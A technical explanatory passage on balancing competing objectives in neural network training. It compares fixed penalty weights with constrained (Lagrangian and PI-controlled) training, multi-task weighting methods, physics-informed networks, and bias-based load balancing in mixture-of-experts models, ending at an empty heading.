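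The same thing can happen with only a few options. Suppose the company with the four phone models shrinks model C from 450 to 300 megabytes, while its error stays at 7%. No other model now dominates C. With memory in hundreds of megabytes, the weighted sums are 5 + 4λ for B, 7 + 3λ for C and 9 + 1.5λ for D. C beats B only if λ is above 2, and it beats D only if λ is below 1.33, so C never has the lowest sum. But if the phone has 350 megabytes free, C is the right choice, since A and B don't fit and D makes more errors.

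Even when the curve bows the right way, evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced solutions. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined the standard technique of mapping the curve by minimizing the sum for many different weights. Each weight fixes a slope, and the solution is where the curve has that slope. On a nearly straight stretch the slope hardly changes, so a tiny change in λ moves the solution a long way. At a sharp bend the slope changes quickly, so many values of λ give almost the same solution. In the MNIST search, multiplying λ by 32, from 0.001 to 0.0316, lowered the density by 16 points, while multiplying it by only 2.4, from 0.178 to 0.422, lowered it by 15.

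### How the model bends the curve

Degrave and Korshunova showed that choosing well-behaved losses isn't enough to rule out the bad case. They minimized the same two losses with the same method and changed only how the model's output depends on its parameters. With one model, the trade-off curve was bowed the right way, and tuning the weight gave any compromise they wanted. With the other, every run ended with one of the losses ignored.

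A constructed example shows how this can happen. Each of two models outputs two numbers, u and v, which also serve as its losses. The first model has u = cos x and v = sin x, as above. The second has u = 1 − sin x and v = 1 − cos x. Both curves run from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as x goes from 0 to π/2. The second curve bows toward the lower left, and its weighted sum is lowest where tan x = 1/λ, so every compromise on it can be reached with some λ, even though both models use the same loss functions.

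Degrave and Korshunova add that real trade-off curves are usually a mixture of both shapes, so a small change in λ can make the solution jump across a bulge to a distant part of the curve. This could explain the sudden drop on TinyImageNet. The curve could also be nearly straight between 80% and 40%, in which case a very precise λ would give 50%. Nobody can draw the full trade-off curve of a large network, so an engineer who sees such a jump can't easily tell whether to keep searching.

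The problem comes from adding the two quantities, and other ways of combining them into one number can avoid it. One option is to minimize the larger of cos x and λ sin x. As x increases, cos x falls and λ sin x rises, so the larger is lowest where they are equal, at tan x = 1/λ. Setting λ to 1.73 then gives x = π/6, which no weighted sum could reach. The engineer still has to find the right λ, and each gradient step uses only the larger term.

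### Letting the algorithm adjust the weight

The constrained method also multiplies the penalty by a λ, but the algorithm changes it during training. It starts from the Lagrangian,

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ(g(θ) − ε),

where f is the loss, g the limited quantity and ε the limit. The task is to find

min over θ of max over λ ≥ 0 of L(θ, λ).

The problem can be seen as a game in which one player chooses the parameters θ to minimize L and the other chooses λ to maximize it. If g is above the limit, the second player can make L arbitrarily large by raising λ. If g is below the limit, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the loss. The first player therefore has to meet the limit, but gains nothing by pushing g further below it.

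In practice, both players take small steps. At each step the algorithm

1. measures g and replaces λ with λ + η(g − ε), or with zero if that is negative, where η (eta) is a step size;
2. moves the parameters downhill on f + λg, using the new λ.

So λ rises while the network breaks the limit and falls when the network is under it. Take the one-parameter example from the start, with error ½(θ − 4)² and a limit of 2 on the penalty ½θ². The right answer is θ = 2. With both step sizes at 0.1 and a start at θ = 4 and λ = 0, training goes as follows:

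| Step | λ | θ | Penalty (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.76 | 7.07 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 2.93 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The algorithm finds λ = 1 without anyone having to guess it, but it overshoots. By step 6 the penalty is under its limit, but λ has built up to 1.87 and keeps pushing θ down. θ rises again only when λ has fallen far enough.

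Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw the same overshoot in a network they trained on MNIST with a density limit of 30%, which ended up sparser than necessary. Their remedy, the dual restart, sets λ to zero as soon as the network meets the limit, so training can immediately focus on the loss. The density then tends to rise slightly above the limit, and λ grows again to bring it back.

### Oscillation and damping

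The swings die out in the example with θ because the Lagrangian is bowl-shaped, but they never die out in the cosine example. Degrave and Korshunova explain the cycle in their second post, *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021). While the solution breaks the limit, λ grows. By the time the solution is back under the limit, λ is large and pushes it further in. Then λ falls to zero, and minimizing the loss carries the solution across the limit again. An engineer who stopped at a lucky moment might believe that the method had worked. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that if the system is running while it learns, each violation could damage equipment or endanger people.

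John Platt and Alan Barr offered a cure at the 1987 NIPS conference on neural networks, whose proceedings came out in 1988. They compared the system to a spring and added friction. In modern notation, the parameters no longer respond to λ alone but to

λ + c(g − ε),

where c is the damping coefficient. When the network breaks the limit, this effective weight is higher than λ. As soon as the network is under the limit, the effective weight is lower than λ, without waiting for λ to drain. At step 12 in the table above, damping with c = 1 would cut the weight from 1.56 to 0.79. That is less than the 1.00 that holds θ at 2, so θ would already be on its way back up.

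The effective weight comes from adding a squared term, (c/2)(g − ε)², to the Lagrangian. The sum is called the augmented Lagrangian, which mathematicians had developed around 1970. For an upper limit, the extra term stops acting once the quantity is well below the limit, so it doesn't push the network further than necessary.

The squared term also puts outcomes with equal totals on a parabola instead of a straight line, and a parabola that curves more sharply than the bulge can touch it in the middle. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the Lagrangian's second derivative at the right answer is −1.155, so that point is a local maximum. Damping adds 0.75c to the second derivative. When c is above about 1.54, the sum is positive and the point becomes a local minimum where gradient descent can settle. Ramirez and colleagues ran a damped method on this example for eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8,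 and it reached arcsin ε to three significant figures every time.

Degrave and Korshunova write that the damping coefficient c affects only how fast training converges, not where it ends up. This is true once c is large enough, but too much damping makes the function very steep in the direction of the constraint. In the cosine example with c = 100, the second derivative is about 74, so a learning rate of 0.03 would make each step overshoot by more than the error it was meant to correct. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe the same trade-off for networks.

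Most people who train networks with constraints instead reduce the swings with PI control, a rule borrowed from industrial controllers. It changes λ by η(g − ε) plus ω times the change in g since the previous step. If the violation is already shrinking, the second term is negative and limits the increase in λ. This worked well, but nobody had proved that it would converge. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that it is the augmented Lagrangian method in another form.

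The main step is to add up all the updates since the start. Their first parts sum to the ordinary λ, while the changes in g cancel in pairs, leaving ω times its latest value minus its first. The latest value gives the damping term with c = ω, and the first gives a constant that a different starting value of λ would absorb. The two methods therefore take the same steps if g must equal ε exactly. For "at most" limits, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove the weaker result that both settle at the same points.

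PI control therefore has the same guarantees as the older method. With enough damping, it converges to any ordinary local solution of the constrained problem if it starts close enough. A local solution is only the best in its neighborhood, so a better network may exist elsewhere, but ordinary training has the same weakness. The two methods are equivalent only when training takes one parameter step for each update of λ. For training that takes several steps per update, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

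### The cost of constrained training

The extra work in each run is small. The algorithm has to store one λ for each constraint, and it has already computed g in order to train the parameters. Ramirez and colleagues timed two tasks:

| Task | Fixed penalty | Constraint | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with a quota | 5.40 s | 5.68 s | 5.2% |
| Sparse network | 8.17 min | 8.30 min | 1.6% |

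Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the true overhead is uncertain but clearly low. At these speeds, seven penalized runs take 57 minutes and one constrained run takes a little over 8. The constrained run's advantage would be smaller if measuring g required an extra pass through a large dataset.

The constrained method has its own settings, most importantly the step size η. If finding a good η took seven runs, the method would save nothing. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on the classification task, which has 200 points in two equal classes. The classifier has to assign at least 70% of the points to class 0, although only half belong there. At least 40 points must therefore get the wrong label, so accuracy can't exceed 80%.

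The researchers tried the same 19 positive values, from 0.0001 to 100, for λ in the penalized version and for η in the constrained one. With a fixed λ, 18 of the 19 classifiers put either about half of the points or nearly all of them in class 0. The exception, trained with λ = 2.15, put 76% there. With the constraint, 15 values of η led to classifiers that put 70% or 69.75% of the points in class 0, with an accuracy of about 80%. The four smallest values led to a lower share because λ grew too slowly. So η still needs to be in a suitable range, but that range was very wide.

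The test somewhat favors the constrained version. Neighboring values of λ in the penalty search differed by a factor of about 2.15, and a finer search between 1 and 4.6 might have found a value that gave 70%. Both versions trained the parameters on a smooth substitute for the count of predictions, the average predicted probability of class 0, because the count itself has no useful slope. But the constrained version also had better information, because it used the actual count to update λ, following a technique by Cotter and colleagues.

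That technique is useful on its own because updating λ requires only the value of g, not its slope. In the demand forecast, measured emissions gave no gradient, but readings from a chimney sensor could still determine when to raise λ. Training would also need an emissions formula whose slope has the right sign, but an error in the size of that slope would matter less, since λ would keep rising until measured emissions were under the limit.

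### Requirements that depend on data

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that a real requirement should be a constraint from the start. Besides the effort of searching and the solutions a penalty can't reach, they object that a penalty makes the requirement something to trade away, so a team can relax it without anyone noticing. That danger is real, but it comes from how teams work as much as from the formula. In the MNIST search, the researchers rejected any network that missed the 50% target. A team that checks every penalized model this way can't relax the requirement by accident.

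They also accept several limits to their case, besides the exception for soft preferences. Moderate tuning of a fixed penalty often gives an acceptable result, while constrained training can be delicate and needs more specialized tools. If a designer can build a limit into the network's structure, or can move the parameters back to the nearest values that satisfy it with little computation, doing so is usually better than adjusting λ.

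Their most serious concession is that a network can meet a constraint in training and break it on new data. Sparsity avoids this problem because density depends only on the parameters, so the same half of the gates stay open whatever photograph the network receives. But whether a network meets a limit on unequal error rates between groups of people, or on a chatbot's share of harmful answers, depends on the examples. The algorithm can only adjust λ until the limit holds on the training examples.

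A fixed penalty doesn't solve this either, as Ramirez and colleagues note. An engineer can measure the constrained quantity on held-out data and tighten the limit to leave a margin. For example, if a chatbot trained to give harmful answers to at most 5% of a set of test questions gives them to 7% of new ones, the engineer might retrain it with a limit of 3%. This brings back some of the trial and error, but the engineer is at least adjusting a percentage whose meaning is clear.

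## Multi-task and physics-informed networks: when tuned weights are enough

A limit such as 5% harmful answers requires someone to name an acceptable level, and often nobody can. A self-driving car's network may have to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car or pedestrian and also estimate how far away each pixel is. Its designers simply want both predictions to be as accurate as possible. In multi-task learning, one network learns several such tasks. The tasks usually share most of the parameters, and each has a small output layer of its own. Sharing saves memory and computing time, and what the network learns for one task can help with another. Training minimizes

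total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ,

where L₁ to Lₖ are the losses on the k tasks. With two tasks, the ratio w₂/w₁ does the job of λ.

A physics-informed network has a loss of the same form, but the second term penalizes violations of a physical equation. Tuned weights often work well in both kinds of network, though for different reasons.

### Setting the weights automatically

In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2020), Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues argue that no straightforward rule turns the needs of an application into weights. Preferences may be unknown, change over time, or differ between the teams that use a model. Designers therefore tend to default to equal weights, which can badly hurt one of the tasks. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many methods that set the weights during training.

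Uncertainty weighting, which Alex Kendall, Yarin Gal and Roberto Cipolla published that year, treats the errors on each task as random noise with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts σ along with the network's parameters. If the errors follow a bell curve and L is the mean squared error, each task contributes

L/(2σ²) + log σ.

A large σ reduces the task's weight, while the log σ term keeps σ from growing without limit. For a given L, the sum is lowest at σ² = L, so the weight settles at 1/(2L), and a task with ten times the loss gets a tenth of the weight. This solves the problem of units, since restating demand in gigawatt-hours would no longer change the balance. But substituting σ² = L leaves ½ + ½ log L for each task, so a 1% cut in any task's loss counts the same, whether or not the designers value the tasks equally.

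GradNorm, also from 2018, by Zhao Chen and colleagues, rescales the tasks' gradients during training, because the same loss function can produce much larger values on one task than on another.

Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun applied a different idea to neural networks, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. Peitz and Hotegni give its update rule. At each step, the algorithm finds the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the length of the combined gradient

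w₁∇L₁ + … + wₖ∇Lₖ

as small as possible. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Unless the combined gradient is zero, a small enough step lowers every loss.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and the slopes are (9, 2) for task 1 and (−3, 2) for task 2. Adding them gives (6, 4). With a learning rate of 0.01, a step against that sum lowers the first loss by about 0.62 but raises the second by 0.10. The shortest weighted average of the two slopes, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, is (0, 2). A step against it lowers both losses by about 0.04, so the first loss falls far more slowly than it did with the sum.

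The algorithm stops wherever some weighted combination of the gradients is zero, which can be almost anywhere. In the one-parameter example from the start, the slopes of the error and the penalty oppose each other everywhere between θ = 0 and θ = 4, so a run that starts at θ = 1 or θ = 3 stays there. The user cannot steer the result, which *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning* (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024) lists as the method's main weakness.

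Later methods use the gradients in other ways. PCGrad, for instance, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient. Most of these methods need a separate gradient for every task, whereas a weighted sum needs only one backward pass.

### Equal weights with ordinary regularization

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether more complex methods do better than simply adding up the losses with every weight equal to 1. They compared this baseline with multiple-gradient descent, PCGrad and several other methods, including one that draws new weights at random at every step. They applied the same standard regularization to all of them: weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping.

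The four benchmarks were Multi-MNIST, in which the network reads two overlapping digits; CelebA, in which it answers 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces; Cityscapes, in which it labels street scenes and estimates depths; and Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm learns 10 or 50 tasks by reinforcement learning. No method clearly beat equal weights on any of them. PCGrad's average on the 50 robot tasks was slightly higher than that of equal weights, but the difference was not statistically significant.

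The differences in speed were much larger. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as equal weights. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with equal weights took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods took more than a week.

The CelebA experiment used only three runs per method, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. But Kurin and colleagues also give a plausible reason for the lack of a gain, which is that the specialized methods mostly act as regularizers. When they removed dropout and weight decay on CelebA, the equal-weight network overfit sooner than the others, and stopping its training earlier closed the gap. Multiple-gradient descent can stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, which has an effect similar to early stopping. They call this a partial explanation and don't rule out settings in which equal weights do worse.

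### Tuned weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead of fixing them at 1. They trained networks to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as changing the weights. Combining nine shares with six learning rates gave 54 models for each trade-off curve.

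For Chinese and German, the results of every specialized method fell on the same curve as those of the weighted sums. In most of these runs the automatic weights hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. Romanian was different because it had only 610,320 training examples, against 40.9 million for French. In training, better results for one language meant worse results for the other, but on test sentences a weight split of about 30 to 70 was best for both. The specialized methods set nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

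Computing separate gradients also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues instead trained a network four times as deep on a plain weighted sum of the losses. This was still faster, at 5.5 steps per second, and improved both translations.

If the specialized methods don't help, it is puzzling that so many papers reported gains. Xin and colleagues compared published error rates on CelebA with their own:

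| Method | Range in other papers | Test error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.71–9.99% | 9.23% | 8.73% |
| PCGrad | 8.69–10.01% | 9.35% | 8.89% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 8.25–10.82% | 9.53% | 9.24% |

Results for a single method differ by up to 2.57 points across papers, while the three methods differ by only 0.30 points on the same test. Xin and colleagues suspect that many authors tuned the learning rate and weight decay of their baselines too little. Some may also have reported errors on the validation images they had used to choose the model, which makes the results look better.

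The two studies disagree about Cityscapes, where the labeling loss is about ten times the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, most of the best compromises gave labeling a weight below 0.2. Part of the disagreement may arise because Kurin and colleagues could take the network from a different point in training for each measure of accuracy. This hides some of the trade-off that a user with a single network would face.

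Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, also found that equal weights were rarely best. They paired tasks or types of image from four collections of 55,000 to 410,000 training images, then tried different weights in networks of several depths and widths. Some unequal weighting usually did better, even on a benchmark that scores models by the plain average of the same losses. The ranking of weights was often similar in small and large networks, so an engineer can search for good weights with a small network and reuse them in a large one.

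Royer and colleagues compared each shared network with networks of the same size trained on one task each. Sharing worked better as networks grew. For photographs paired with sketches, it went from worse than separate training to better.

### When the network is too small

These experiments can't show that a weighted sum finds every good compromise. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can miss some, at least in linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. If there are at least as many shared units as tasks, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could. The trade-off curve is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. With fewer shared units, the tasks compete, and some balanced compromises may be unsupported, like the middle of the arc in the cosine example.

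A small constructed example shows why. Three tasks have targets y₁, y₂ and y₃, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of −0.2. The network computes one shared number, which each task multiplies by its own parameter. The inputs allow that number to be any mix of the three targets.

| Shared number | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Loss on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2y₁ − y₂ − y₃ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
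| 2y₂ − y₁ − y₃ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2y₃ − y₁ − y₂ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2y₂ + 2y₃ − y₁ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last network is Pareto-optimal and is the best choice for a designer who cares most about the weakest task, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.64. The weighted sums of the other three networks average 0.60 whatever the weights are, so at least one of them is always below 0.64.

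Cortes and colleagues propose training against the worst possible weights, which would find the balanced network. If any weights are allowed, this means minimizing the largest loss, which makes sense only when the losses are on comparable scales. Hu and colleagues suggest randomization instead. Picking one of the three lopsided networks at random for each input would give an expected loss of 0.60 on every task, which is better than 0.64. But the designer would have to store three networks, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing one.

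This theory conflicts with the experiments less than it first seems to. Hu and colleagues note that nonlinear networks can also be wide enough to fit all tasks at once, and Kurin and colleagues' CelebA network seems to have been close to that. Without regularization, the training loss on every task fell rapidly toward its minimum. Xin and colleagues used small translation networks to make the languages compete, but each network learned only two. In a linear network with one shared unit and two tasks, the possible losses lie on an ellipse, or on a straight line in the borderline case, so every compromise is supported. The failure in the table therefore requires a third task. On a real dataset, Hu and colleagues found that specialized methods could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums missed.

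### Learning the weights in one run

In 2025, Sakaridis proposed learning the loss weights by gradient descent together with the network's parameters. Without constraints this fails, because the easiest way to lower the total loss is to shrink all the weights toward zero. Sakaridis therefore makes the weights add up to 1 and adds a penalty that favors equal weights.

He tested the method on a network that estimates depth from one photograph and has three losses. He compared it with a grid of nine fixed combinations of weights, which took 20 GPU-days each to train, or 180 in total. The single run with learned weights scored 71.1 on the main depth measure, while the grid scored between 67.7 and 70.4. Equal weights tied for the best score in the grid. On a second task, labeling street scenes in bad weather, learned weights scored 45.29% on the test images and the best fixed weights scored 44.52%.

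These gains are modest, and it is not clear that the method finds better weights. In the street-scene task, the learned weights ended at about 0.04 and 0.96, while the best fixed weights were 0.5 and 0.5. If the final values explained the gain, fixed weights close to them should have done well too. The benefit may come from changing the weights during training. The method also still needs tuning, because the penalty for unequal weights has its own weight, which Sakaridis set to 20 for the depth network and 200 for the street scenes.

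His method also uses no information about what the designers want. Apart from the pull toward equality, gradient descent raises the weight of whichever loss is smaller, since that lowers the total. This is acceptable when the extra losses are only there to improve one main prediction, but it would be a poor way to decide between two tasks that both matter.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network approximates an unknown function. For example, it might take a position on a metal rod and a time as inputs and output the temperature there at that time. The heat equation relates how fast the temperature changes to how sharply it curves along the rod. Backpropagation can compute the output's slopes with respect to position and time as well as parameters, so training can measure how far the output is from satisfying the equation.

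The physics loss includes the average squared violation of the equation over a set of chosen points, plus squared errors in the starting temperatures and at the ends of the rod. The data loss is the usual squared error on measurements. Designers add the two losses, each multiplied by a weight, because the equation can supply information that scarce measurements lack. Akhter and colleagues write that most people either set both weights to 1 or adjust them by trial and error.

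With exact measurements, these two goals don't conflict. The true temperature function fits the data and satisfies the equation, so both losses can reach zero together. Any positive weights then give the same best solution. The weights can still determine whether training finds that solution, because equations that contain derivatives can produce gradients of very different sizes.

In a constructed example, the unknown function u(x) repeats every 2π and has to satisfy u″ = −100 sin 10x and u(0) = 1. The answer is u = 1 + sin 10x. Let the model be a sin 10x + b, with parameters a and b that both start at 0. Taking the second derivative multiplies the sine by 100, and squaring the violation multiplies that factor by itself, so the total loss with equal weights is

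5,000(a − 1)² + (b − 1)².

The slopes at the start are −10,000 for a and −2 for b. With a learning rate above 0.0002, a would overshoot by more at each step. At 0.0001, a reaches 1 in a single step, but b is only 0.18 after 1,000 steps. The model then satisfies the differential equation exactly, but its prediction is too low by 0.82 everywhere. Getting b to within 0.01 of its correct value takes about 23,000 steps. Multiplying the second term by 5,000 would make the two slopes equal, and both parameters would reach their correct values in one step.

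Here the weight speeds up training without a tradeoff. Akhter and colleagues list several papers that adjust the loss weights of physics-informed networks during training to make it more stable and help it converge.

Reweighting can't help if the imbalance is inside one term. Suppose the model also contains c sin x, where the right value of c is 0. The physics loss gains ½c², which is 10,000 times flatter than the part that depends on a. Multiplying the physics loss by any weight scales both parts equally, so c still approaches 0 very slowly. Mathematicians call such a loss badly conditioned. Optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each parameter, which would solve the problem in this example. In a real network they help less, because each parameter affects both fast and slow ripples.

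Akhter and colleagues used Adam to train small networks on the logistic equation, a model of population growth. With a constant learning rate, the losses later began to jump unpredictably, and the jumps started earlier in networks with a higher weight on the physics term. Lowering the learning rate whenever progress stalled made the loss curves smooth.

### Misreading a trade-off curve

To choose the weights carefully, engineers can train the network at many weight values and plot data loss against physics loss. Akhter and colleagues describe several ways to misread such a plot.

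One mistake is to see a trade-off where none exists. A study trained networks on the logistic and heat equations with exact data and with increasing amounts of random noise. With exact data, different weights gave nearly the same results, and the small differences came from imperfect training. Real trade-off curves appeared only with noise, because no function can then fit every measurement and also obey the equation. An earlier study had plotted trade-off curves for physics-informed networks without adding any noise.

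A small network can also create a conflict between goals. Akhter and colleagues studied a harder problem, a fluid heated from below, using data from a numerical simulation with only slight errors. They compared a network of 5 layers with 50 units each to one of 10 layers with 100 units each. The smaller network showed the stronger trade-off because it could not represent the solution well.

The scale of the axes can also mislead. Suppose three runs have data and physics losses of (0.01, 0.81), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.81, 0.01). On ordinary axes, the point halfway between the outer two is (0.41, 0.41). Both of the middle run's losses are lower, so the curve bends toward the origin. On logarithmic axes, the halfway point is (0.09, 0.09), and the same run appears to lie on an outward bulge. The earlier study used logarithmic axes and reported such bulges. Akhter and colleagues consider them an artifact,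 partly because the study used weighted sums, which normally can't reach points on a true bulge.

Finally, some points may come from unfinished training. After 400 passes through the logistic data, the losses had leveled off and training seemed complete, but several networks were still worse than others on both losses. Discarding these dominated points makes the plot cleaner, but finding the true curve requires more training.

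### Conflict and the cost of searching

Whether tuned weights are enough depends first on whether the goals conflict. Akhter and colleagues suggest checking whether the gradients point in opposite directions, but this can happen even when the goals are compatible. The slopes (9, 2) and (−3, 2) from the earlier example partly oppose each other, yet they could belong to two tasks that share the same best parameters. Royer and colleagues also found that conflicts between gradients arise naturally during training and hardly depend on the weights or the size of the network. Their comparison with single-task networks is more informative. If a shared network matches separate ones of the same size on every task, the tasks interfere little with each other. If it falls short, a larger network may help more than better weights.

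When a conflict remains, engineers face different decisions with the two kinds of network. A physics-informed network has one underlying goal, to predict the true function. Noise makes its two losses conflict, but an engineer can still pick the weights that give the best predictions on reliable held-out measurements, as with weight decay. In Akhter and colleagues' tests on the logistic equation, giving noisy data too much weight moved the predictions away from the exact solution. A network that labels street scenes and estimates depth has two goals, and held-out data can't determine how much labeling accuracy a meter of depth error is worth.

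The search also takes more compute as the number of tasks grows. Nine values of the weight may be plenty for two tasks, but with seven tasks, five values for each of the six free weights already make 15,625 combinations. Sakaridis's depth network took 20 GPU-days per run, and at that rate the grid would take about 856 years on one GPU. For such cases, Royer and colleagues recommend population-based training, which trains several networks side by side and repeatedly replaces the weights of the worst with variations on those of the best.

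## Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models: a penalty replaced by a feedback rule

In some networks the second goal has an obvious target, so a simple feedback rule can replace the tuned weight. A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and training suffers if a few of them process most of the input. The target is an equal share of the input for each expert. Developers first pursued it with a penalty, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since replaced most of that penalty with a self-adjusting rule.

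### Routers and experts

In an ordinary language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the parameters of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component, the router, scores every expert for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process it. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its score and adds the results. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run for each example. This allows a model to have many parameters while keeping computation low. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the series' two models has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

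Without some correction, routers tend to favor a few experts. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a cycle in which the experts that receive more tokens get more training, so the router chooses them even more often and the others stay undertrained. Uneven loads also leave hardware idle, because the experts usually run on different chips and the next layer can't start until the busiest expert finishes.

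### The balancing penalty

A common form of the penalty comes from Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*:

α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ.

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i over the same tokens. The sum runs over all experts. The penalty weight is α, which does the job of λ. In a constructed example with four experts and one expert per token, the formula gives:

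| Routing | fᵢ | Pᵢ | N × Σ fᵢPᵢ | Penalty at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Uneven | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.0136 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 0.0400 |

The fractions fᵢ come from counts, so the penalty has a useful slope only with respect to the probabilities Pᵢ. That slope is αNfᵢ, which in the uneven case is 2.8α for the first expert and 0.4α for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore mainly lowers the router's probabilities for the busiest expert. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) compares this to congestion. When fᵢ and Pᵢ are about equal, the penalty is roughly αNΣfᵢ², which works like a toll that rises with the traffic at each expert.

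The formula is an imperfect measure of balance because, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out, balanced routing doesn't give the lowest possible penalty. Suppose there are two experts, and the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.51 for 60% of the tokens and 0.10 for the rest. Expert 1 then receives 60% of the tokens, but its average probability is 0.346. The sum multiplied by N is 0.94, which is lower than the 1.00 for a perfectly even split.

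### The conflict over α

Even loads can conflict with good predictions because text doesn't divide evenly into kinds. Suppose 40% of all tokens are computer code, and one of four experts is the best at predicting code. Under an even load, that expert can take only 25% of all tokens, so code tokens amounting to at least 15% of the total must go to experts that predict them less well. A large α pushes the router toward this outcome. With a small α, the loads stay uneven and some experts may learn very little.

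The router's scores depend on numbers that earlier layers compute for each token, so the penalty's gradient also changes those layers' parameters, for a purpose unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call such gradients "interference gradients" in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*.

Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the training loss. Wang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero on their own model. Small values led to collapse and large ones made predictions notably worse, so they chose 0.001 as a reasonable compromise. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that the terms of the loss also change in size at different rates during training, so their weights need careful calibration.

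In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), researchers trained 16 simple experts on artificial data. Encouraging the model to use them equally could make training less likely to reach a good solution in the time allowed, even when the data called for equal use.

### Adjusting a bias instead

Wang and colleagues removed the penalty and gave each expert a number called a bias, which starts at zero. The router adds the biases to the scores when it chooses experts. The layer then ignores them and multiplies each chosen expert's output by the original score. After each batch of training data, the algorithm

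1. counts how many tokens each expert received and computes the average;
2. lowers the bias of every expert above the average by a small amount u, and raises the bias of every expert below it by u.

Wang and colleagues set u to 0.001. The table shows one update in a constructed example with 1,000 tokens, four experts and one expert per token. The average load is 250 tokens per expert, and all biases start at zero. The last two columns show a token from the next batch.

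| Expert | Tokens received | New bias | Next token's score | Score plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −0.001 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 2 | 250 | 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| 3 | 200 | +0.001 | 0.4985 | 0.4995 |
| 4 | 150 | +0.001 | 0.2000 | 0.2010 |

The biases move this token from expert 1 to expert 3, and the layer multiplies expert 3's output by 0.4985, not 0.4995. If expert 3's score had been 0.38, moving the token would have taken more than 60 such updates. The rule therefore moves first the tokens for which the router has the weakest preference.

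Training treats the biases as constants, so no balancing gradient reaches the model's parameters. The rule also needs only the token counts, which gradient descent could not use. Balancing still has a drawback, since it sends some tokens to their second-choice expert and each expert learns from the tokens it receives. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* describes all balancing mechanisms as trading expert quality for even use.

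Han and Zhong show that each bias acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that its expert receive an equal share of tokens. They prove that if the scores never change and u is small enough, every expert's load eventually stays within N − 1 tokens of that share. In their own test model, with 64 experts, six experts per token and about 262,000 tokens per batch, this would keep each load within 63 tokens of a share of roughly 24,600. In real training, the scores keep changing. For scores that vary randomly, they prove instead that the total shortfall grows at most logarithmically, and only for certain step sizes.

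A method called Expert Choice also balances the load, but does so through the model's structure, by having each expert pick the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues explain that a later token can then affect which expert processes an earlier one, which leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. When they had experts pick from chunks of 512 tokens, the loss dropped by an abnormal 10% or so. Shuffling the tokens first reduced the drop, which supports their explanation.

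### How well the bias rule works

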